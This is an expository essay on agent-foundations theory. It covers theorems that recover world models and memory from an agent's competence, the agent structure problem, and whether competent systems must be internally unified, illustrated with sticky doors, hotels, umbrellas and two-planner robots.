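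An agent that loses at most 3% on the bet about rain therefore makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. But low regret constrains an agent's choices only on bets with a clear favourite. If the chance of rain were 0.51, an agent could make the wrong bet three times out of four and still lose less than 3%.

Nayebi first applies this to the either-or goals from the sticky door, in an environment whose states the agent can see. If the average regret over all such goals is $\bar\delta$, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

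$$\frac{2}{\sqrt N}+\frac{\bar\delta}{0.75}$$

where $N$ is the number of tries. (The proof allows other pairs of constants in place of 2 and 0.75, and there is a further term that shrinks as $1/N$.) With 10,000 tries and an average regret of 0.03, the bound is about 0.06. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, unlike in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. This is the cost of using an average, since an agent with a low average regret could be completely wrong about a small share of the transitions.

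The recovered probabilities describe what would happen after each action, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each lights a lamp half the time. In one version of the machine, a hidden coin decides whether the lamp lights, whichever button the agent presses. In another, the second button reverses the coin's result. If the agent presses the first button and the lamp lights, pressing the second button instead would also have lit it in the first version, but not in the second. Nayebi proves that even an agent optimal for all the either-or goals need not distinguish such machines.

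### Predictions when part of the world is hidden

When the agent sees only part of the state, its choices can't in general reveal the probabilities that govern the hidden part, so Nayebi aims to recover predictions about tests instead. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "wait four hours, and the thermometer reads above 38 degrees". The predictive state is the list of the probabilities of all such results, given what has happened so far.

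An agent with low average regret on bets about these results must back the likelier side in most clear cases. Its bets need not reveal how likely the result is, because an agent that thinks the chance is 60% makes the same bet as one that thinks it is 90%. Nayebi constructs environments that have different predictive states but the same optimal bets.

The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the result and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. This is the same device that gave the traveller's utility for the mountains. With ten lotteries whose chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an optimal agent that gives the result a chance of 80% prefers the bet to eight of them. The share of lotteries it turns down is our estimate. If we use $K$ lotteries and the average regret is $\bar\delta$, then the mean squared error is at most

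$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an agent without regret and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01. If we further assume that the predictions change linearly with each new observation, the same method can also recover the rule by which they change.

### What the agent must remember

Suppose a program monitors a patient whose temperature is normal. If he took a fever medicine an hour ago, there is an 80% chance that the fever will return by evening. If he took nothing, the chance is 20%. A program that remembers only the latest reading has to bet on fever with the same probability in both cases. Betting on fever more often helps it in the first case and hurts it equally in the second, so its average regret over the two is 0.375 however often it bets on fever.

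If cases like this make up a tenth of the evaluation, the program's average regret is at least 0.0375. A program with a lower average must therefore retain whether the patient took the medicine, at least in some of these cases. Nayebi proves this for any two histories that end in the same observation but call for clearly different bets. The theorem applies to any kind of memory and doesn't assume that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule.

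If the right bet in a test depends on which of several regimes is in force, the agent's memory has to keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares this to the way moods affect many decisions at once, but stresses that the comparison is about function, not feelings. If two agents both have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, then their memories are the same apart from the labels. This result depends heavily on the second condition, which real agents presumably don't meet because they remember many things that nobody tests.

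### Does competence require modules?

The result most relevant to internal structure is what Nayebi calls informational modularity. Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about the weather and questions about prices. Low average regret then limits how often the memory can merge two histories that call for clearly different bets within any one block. The limit is weaker for blocks that come up rarely. If the bets are at least as clear as those about the fever and average regret is 0.01, merged histories can account for at most about 5% of cases in a block that makes up half the tests. The limit is 53% in a block that makes up a twentieth of the tests.

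This shows that an agent can't neglect a whole block of tests if that block is common enough. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate module for each block. An agent that needs to know whether the air is damp and whether the harvest was good could store the two facts separately, or it could store a single number from 1 to 4 that represents their combination. Both memories satisfy the theorem, so the term "modularity" overstates the result.

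### When nobody says which environment it is

In all the theorems so far, the agent learns from its instructions what has changed or which bet it faces. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that knows its goal but has to work out from what it sees which of several environments it is in. At each step it stores something about its history in memory, and it chooses its action from the memory and the goal, using the same rule in every environment.

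Consider a robot that delivers meals in two hotels. The lobbies are identical, but the streets outside look different. The kitchen is to the left in one hotel and to the right in the other. Suppose any near-optimal robot reaches the lobby at the tenth step in at least 90% of runs, and a wrong turn there loses it the equivalent of one coin at that moment. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that always turned the wrong way would lose at least $0.9\times0.99^{10}$, or about 0.81 coins.

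If the robot's memory in the lobby had the same distribution in both hotels, the robot would turn left equally often in both. It would then take the wrong turn at least half the time in one of them and lose at least 0.41 coins there. A robot that loses less than this in each hotel must therefore have a memory that differs between them. Yamin and colleagues also prove how large the difference must be. If the robot loses at most $\varepsilon$ in each hotel, the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is at least

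$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{0.81}$$

This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ it is at least 0.88. If the two hotels are equally likely, someone who knows how the robot's memory varies in each one could therefore read that memory in the lobby and name the right hotel about 94% of the time.

The theorem requires memory only where it affects what the agent should do. If either turn led to the kitchen in both hotels, the robot could forget which one it was in, even if the carpets upstairs were different. The environments must also look different before the agent has to choose. If the streets looked the same, no robot could do nearly as well as possible in both hotels, so the theorem would not apply to any of them. The red and green doors present the same obstacle, because no policy has low regret in both worlds.

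A second result concerns the environment's dynamics. Yamin and colleagues imagine additional goals, used as probes, for which an action's value depends only on the probabilities of the next states. If the memory contains enough information to estimate these values accurately, one can also approximately decode from it what each action would do next. This is because two histories that leave the same memory lead to the same estimates. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the true value for both histories, the two true values differ by at most 0.02, so actions must have similar consequences after either history.

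This result is less impressive than the one about the hotels because it assumes most of what it concludes. A memory sufficient to estimate the probes' values already contains predictions of the next state. Success at ordinary goals, such as delivering meals, doesn't by itself guarantee such a memory.

### How the theorems compare

| Work | Competence assumed | What varies | What the agent is told or shown | What one can recover |
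|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret after every local change, with decisions that don't affect the environment | The environment | Which change has happened | An approximate causal network of everything that affects utility |
| Richens and colleagues | A fixed share of the best chance of success on every goal up to some depth | The goal | The goal and the full state | The probability of each transition |
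| Nayebi | Low average regret on a collection of bets | The bet and the history | The bet, and sometimes only part of the state | The tested predictions, and limits on what the memory can merge |
| Yamin and colleagues | Nearly the best value for every goal in every environment | The goal and the environment | The goal and the present state, but not the environment | Which environment it is, where this changes the right action |

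The agent in the last row is the most like the learners in earlier sections, but it must do nearly as well from the beginning as an agent that knew the environment. Clues about the environment therefore have to come early, and getting them must not hurt the agent's performance much.

Changing the environment also reveals more about what an agent knows than changing its goal does. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing how variables that change at the same moment affect each other. Suppose the state consists of the barometer's reading and the weather. To plan for any goal involving them, the farmer needs only the chance of each combination tomorrow, given today's state and what he does today. Those chances are consistent with the weather affecting the barometer or the barometer affecting the weather. The farmer needs to know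 which is true only if he has to cope with a glued needle.

Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between two states if none of its goals depend on the difference. For example, a farmer whose barometer always works can be as competent as any other farmer while believing that the needle causes the rain.

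## Would such a theorem show that there is one agent inside?

The farmer's choices can reveal what he knows about rain and barometers, but not how he stores that knowledge or what process turns it into choices. To show that a competent agent is unified in structure, a theorem would have to derive how the agent works inside from what it knows. Researchers call this step the agent structure problem. Scott Garrabrant raised it in 2019 by asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He left both terms undefined, and mostly doubted that anyone could define them in a way that made the answer yes and kept it useful and faithful to the question.

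*Agent structure problem*, an overview by Dovetail, a research group that works on the foundations of agency, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". The difficulty, as with the slot machines, is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The mechanism matters because, as *Behavior versus structure* points out, it determines what a system will do with untried inputs.

### Wentworth's version

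Wentworth's version of the problem, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts from a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He hopes to show that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for instance, the system gets larger.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the premise. One commenter suggests imagining a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. It would have to predict the interference and find responses to new attacks, which is roughly what a world model and a search process are for.

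Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each subsystem has a boundary, which informative influence can cross only through these few channels. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the world model doesn't count as informative influence, because it carries no information about the world.

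Wentworth gives no credit for showing that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts, so the good regulator theorem doesn't count. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers a world model from an agent's policy, wouldn't count by the same standard. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, an assumption Wentworth rules out as unrealistic.

He would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work in all such frameworks. Commenters still proposed counterexamples. They pointed out that a virus can make a whole population cough, and a short program can take over thousands of computers through an undiscovered security flaw, though neither has a world model. Others replied that people develop immunity and programmers fix flaws, so neither system is robust. Natural selection is a harder case, because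 it adapts to such countermeasures but has no obvious part that models or plans.

### An agent without a separate world model

Alex Flint challenged this more directly in the comments by describing a way to convert an agent with a separate world model into one that reaches the same plan without that model.

Suppose a program has to decide how many umbrellas a shop should order. It considers two models, one in which customers will want 10 and one in which they will want 60. The sales records fit the first model four times as well as the second. The penalty for a wrong order is the square of the difference between the order and the number customers want. A conventional program would calculate weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the models, store them, and search for the best order, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 umbrellas.

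Flint's version starts with any order, such as zero. It picks one of the models at random, scores it against the records, and moves the order slightly towards what would be best if that model were true, with a bigger move for a better score. It then discards the model and the score, and repeats the process. With small enough steps, the order settles near 20, but the program never stores the belief that the first model is four times as likely as the second. This takes extra computation, because the program has to score the models repeatedly.

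Flint concluded that the best agents can't all have separate modelling and planning, because every agent that separates them has an equally good counterpart that doesn't. A reader asked how the program could use models without creating them, and Flint replied that he meant only that the two activities could be thoroughly mixed together in the code. The reader then asked whether the program still has to do its modelling independently of its planning, which is a fair question because scoring a model against the records is a distinct step in Flint's recipe. According to a reply to another commenter, a supposed counterexample may only show that the problem statement left something out.

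Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most *efficient* version of such a program must separate the two. In another of his examples, a computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more of the ones that did best. It is hard to say where this system keeps a world model. If engineers speed it up by training a predictor on the robots' video recordings and searching for designs it predicts will do well, the system gains an obvious world model and search process. Limited resources may therefore produce the structure.

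The umbrella program also shows that having separate modules and being unified are different properties. It has no separate world model, but any sales record can affect its order, so it passes the test the two clerks failed.

### Lookup tables and limits on size

A lookup table is the simplest way to get competent behaviour without much structure. The table for the slot machines needed billions of rows, but the rule behind it fits in a few lines. This suggests that a size limit would exclude lookup tables.

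*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how many tests this takes. Suppose a table has $N$ entries in total, counting inputs and outputs, and the $i$th distinct entry appears $n_i$ times. Even with the most efficient code, the table takes up at least

$$\sum_i n_i\log_2\frac{N}{n_i}$$

bits. If a program is 8,000 bits long and gives 413 correct answers, with all the inputs and outputs different, it can't be a table, because a table would need slightly more than 8,000 bits. If every answer is yes or no, in equal numbers, it takes 649 correct answers, because repeated outputs take up less room. A program of 8 million bits has to give about 214,000 different answers.

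This rules out a pure table, but not a program that combines a table with calculation. A program that squares the last digit of any number could extract the digit by calculation and then look up its square in a ten-row table. As one commenter noted, almost all real programs combine the two. Passing the test also doesn't show that the program computes the intended function, since a different function may give the same outputs on the tested inputs.

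Garrabrant had a different answer to the lookup table. The only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent may be to have an agent fill it in, so he allowed the agent-like architecture to be somewhere in the program's history. On this reading, a wasp's fixed routine is evidence of a search that evolution carried out long ago. This saves the conjecture but makes it less useful for showing that there is one agent inside, because the history may involve any number of agents, such as a committee that filled in the table.

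Alex Altair and colleagues included a limit on size when they sketched a formal version of the problem in 2024. They imagine running every policy in some class in every environment in another class. The environments have to be varied, because a simple trick may work in all of them otherwise. In mazes without loops, for example, following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit. They then discard the policies that perform badly or have long descriptions, and ask how agent-like the rest are. The theorem they hope for would have the form

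$$\text{struct}(\pi)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

for every policy $\pi$ that comes within $\delta$ of ideal performance after $t$ steps and has a description of at most $n$ bits. Here "struct" is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a table, and $\epsilon$ should tend to zero as $t$ grows and $\delta$ shrinks. The limit $n$ must leave room for at least one real agent, or nothing will perform well.

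The sketch doesn't define "struct", so the theorem doesn't yet have a precise statement to prove. Its working idea of an agent is a system with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. A committee of two ideal agents would contain two of each, and the sketch doesn't specify whether the committee's score should be 1.

### Results since 2025

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a limited result about a policy's mechanism from its performance. It models a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states that reads its goal and history one symbol at a time. Performance is the policy's chance of success summed over all starting points and goals. The paper examines how fast performance grows as the environment grows, rather than limiting the size of the policy.

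Suppose a maze has one exit, and for every sequence of left and right turns there is a starting point from which that sequence leads out. A lamp at each junction shows the correct turn, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end. The table shows the number of starting points from which each policy can escape. The lookup-table policy has entries for every starting point within ten turns of the exit, and turns left whenever it has no entry.

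| Farthest starting point | Always turn left | Lookup table | Follow the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 10 | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| 20 turns | 20 | 2,056 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 turns | 30 | 2,066 | 2,147,483,646 |

Once the lookup table runs out of entries, it improves no faster than its default action. A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore can't be a lookup table. It must choose each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, and the post concludes that the diagram of its internal states contains at least two cycles. Cycles let a finite machine treat inputs of different lengths alike. The post acknowledges that this is a long way from an agent. The robot that follows the lamps is an example, since it needs neither a world model nor a plan.

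In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and an agent whose action depends only on the present state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in some states turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. If all environments are equally likely at the start, each policy is therefore best in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to $1/m^n$ of them, which gives $n\log_2 m$ bits of information. This holds for any non-constant reward that depends on the state.

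With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a complete description of the environment would require 1,900 probabilities. Writing down the policy as a list of 20 actions takes the same 46 bits. The list contains as much information about the environment as any optimal agent's policy could, yet it has almost no internal structure. If we cut the list in half and gave each half to a different controller, each would have about 23 bits. Harwood and colleagues say that their result does not concern the form a world model takes.

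Two other papers extend the theorem about agents that pursue many goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that the theorem still holds for agents that choose at random and for less general agents. It also shows that the theorem can fail when every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy may then not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover predictions of what the agent will observe, if an experimenter can return the environment to an earlier situation and test the agent repeatedly. Like the original theorem, both papers draw conclusions about information.

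### Two planners and a router

We can now test whether competence implies unity. The arguments from here on are inferences from the theorems and don't appear in the papers.

Suppose a robot contains two planners, each with its own complete model of the environment. They learned from different records and never communicate. A router assigns each goal to one planner by a fixed rule, and that planner stays in control until the attempt ends. The robot's chance of achieving a goal is therefore that of the planner in charge. If each planner's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance on every goal it receives, the same is true of the robot on every goal. The robot then meets the condition of the theorem by Richens and colleagues, so its policy determines a model of the environment.

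We can use the sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes, to find out what this model looks like. Planner A believes the rate is 29%, and planner B believes it is 31%. As before, the bell commits the robot to at most $k$ openings and the horn to more than $k$, this time in 100 pushes. The router gives goals with even $k$ to planner A and goals with odd $k$ to planner B.

| $k$ | Planner in charge | First action | Best first action |
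|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A | Horn | Horn |
| 29 | B | Horn | Horn |
| 30 | A | Bell | Bell |
| 31 | B | Bell | Bell |

The robot switches from the horn to the bell at $k=30$, so we recover a rate of 30%. This is the true rate, but neither planner's estimate is 30%. The recovered model describes the robot's policy and isn't stored anywhere inside the robot.

The version of the procedure that recovers an agent's own beliefs can't establish unity either, because it assumes that the agent has one model.

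The robot also satisfies Wentworth's hoped-for conclusion twice, because each of its two planners takes in a goal, has a world model to consult, and returns a plan. A proof of his conjecture would show that a competent system contains *at least* one world model and one search process, but unity requires exactly one of each.

### What competence does force

The two planners can't be as independent as they look. Suppose someone oils the door so that it opens on 60% of pushes, and only planner A finds out. Given the goal with $k=45$, planner B rings the bell because it still expects about 31 openings. It then has about a 0.2% chance of success, whereas the horn would have made success almost certain. For the robot to stay competent after such changes, both planners must learn about them. They could share a memory, send each other messages, or each watch the door.

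Goals that draw on two areas of knowledge create a similar pressure. Suppose one planner has information only about the house and the other only about the garden, and the robot must either ring the bell and fetch a cup or sound the horn and fetch a rake. The right choice depends on which errand is more likely to succeed, so something in the robot has to compare the two chances. Each planner could report a single number, as the clerks did, without getting any information about the other's area. A competent robot must therefore combine the relevant information somewhere for each goal, but not necessarily in the same place for every goal.

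Competence also limits how far the planners can disagree. If A's estimate of some probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $P$, and so is B's, then

$$|P_A-P_B|\;\le\;|P_A-P|+|P-P_B|\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

The theorem gives a value for $\varepsilon$ when each planner on its own is competent at enough goals that depend on $P$. In the sticky door example, planners whose chance of success is at least half the best possible can disagree by up to about 0.13 with goals of 100 pushes, and up to about 0.04 with goals of 1,000. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of goals for each probability, so the bound can apply to a planner that doesn't handle every goal.

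This argument has three gaps. It doesn't apply to a fact that only one planner needs, so the garden planner can believe anything about the kitchen. It also allows planners to disagree by a large factor about how likely a rare event is, as with the door that opens once in 2,000 pushes, and this would matter a great deal if there were a trap behind the door. Finally, two planners in a fixed environment could hold opposite views about whether the needle causes the rain, since the farmer could do without knowing that.

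Within these limits, the parts of a competent system should agree about the facts they all use. In Critch's theorem, a player who predicts better gains influence, which is why each wet day multiplied the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 9. If the planners bargained this way, each opening of the sticky door would change the ratio of their weights by a factor of only about 1.07. Parts that agree this closely have little reason to bet against each other, so a good compromise between them would come close to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

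### Agreeing on facts but not on ends

No similar argument shows that the parts must want the same things. Ana and Ben would still disagree about the heating even if both forecast perfectly ($\varepsilon=0$).

The theorem about agents with many goals is especially weak here, because it assumes that the agent's goals come from outside. It covers how well the agent achieves those goals, but not what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

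The planners can have opposing aims of their own and still serve the goals they receive. Many of the theorem's goals have no deadline, such as "reach the kitchen eventually". Suppose planner A shares Ana's taste in temperature and planner B shares Ben's. Before going to the kitchen, A cools the house, while B warms it. Each then completes the task with the best possible chance of success. When a goal mentions the temperature, they follow the goal. The robot has a failure rate of zero on every goal, yet its two planners undo each other's work as Ana and Ben did.

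A stricter standard of competence would leave less room for this. If delay or fuel counted against the robot, the planners could follow their own preferences only within the regret that the standard permits. Harwood and colleagues prove that with a single reward function, in almost every environment, exactly one of the policies they consider is optimal. An exactly optimal system therefore has no freedom to serve any other end, so its behaviour must be unified, though this holds only if it is exactly optimal. Even then, its structure need not be unified, as the example of the list of 20 actions cut in half shows.

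### What a theorem of unity would need

A theorem whose premises concern only an agent's policy cannot show that the agent is unified in structure. Any unified agent could be replaced by two copies of itself with separate memories. Both copies see everything that happens, but one chooses the actions on odd steps and the other on even steps. The pair has the same policy as the original agent, so it has the same regret on every task, and any premise about behaviour that holds for the original also holds for the pair.

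A theorem of unity would therefore need a resource limit, and the choice of resource matters. Limiting the length of the description, as Altair and colleagues do, excludes lookup tables but hardly affects the copies, because "run this program twice" adds only a few bits. A limit on working memory would exclude the copies, since two separate memories take up twice the space. It would still allow two specialists who divide the work without overlap, because sharing a memory saves space only when several parts need the same knowledge.

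Such a limit also does much less to unify goals than to unify beliefs. A second model of the environment with 20 states would contain another 1,900 probabilities, while a second preferred temperature takes only five bits. To exclude conflicting goals, the theorem would need a standard of competence that penalises the waste they cause.

It would also need a definition of a part. Wentworth's boundary is a possible starting point. A part could be a subsystem that has its own goal and affects the rest only through a narrow channel. The definition would have to specify how narrow the channel must be, since otherwise anyone could divide a single memory in two and call each half a part. It would also have to work without anyone naming the parts in advance, a difficulty that Kosoy's proposed detector is meant to overcome.

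We also need a measure of how far the parts "work at cross purposes", as Demski and Garrabrant put it. It should be zero for two strangers who both aim at Ana's comfort, and positive for Ana and Ben. One candidate is the gain that all the parts could share by adopting a common policy, as Ana and Ben could by settling on 20 degrees. But this gain is zero once they have settled, even though they still want different things and might come into conflict if circumstances changed. A better measure would have to account for what each part would do if it had sole control.

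Finally, the theorem's conclusion would have to be about mechanism. It might be that in any system with at most $M$ bits of memory and at most $\delta$ regret on a certain range of tasks, no two parts conflict by more than some small amount, and evidence that reaches any part can change every choice it is relevant to. Like Wentworth's conjecture, the theorem could allow exceptions, provided they are rare among the systems that training or evolution would produce.
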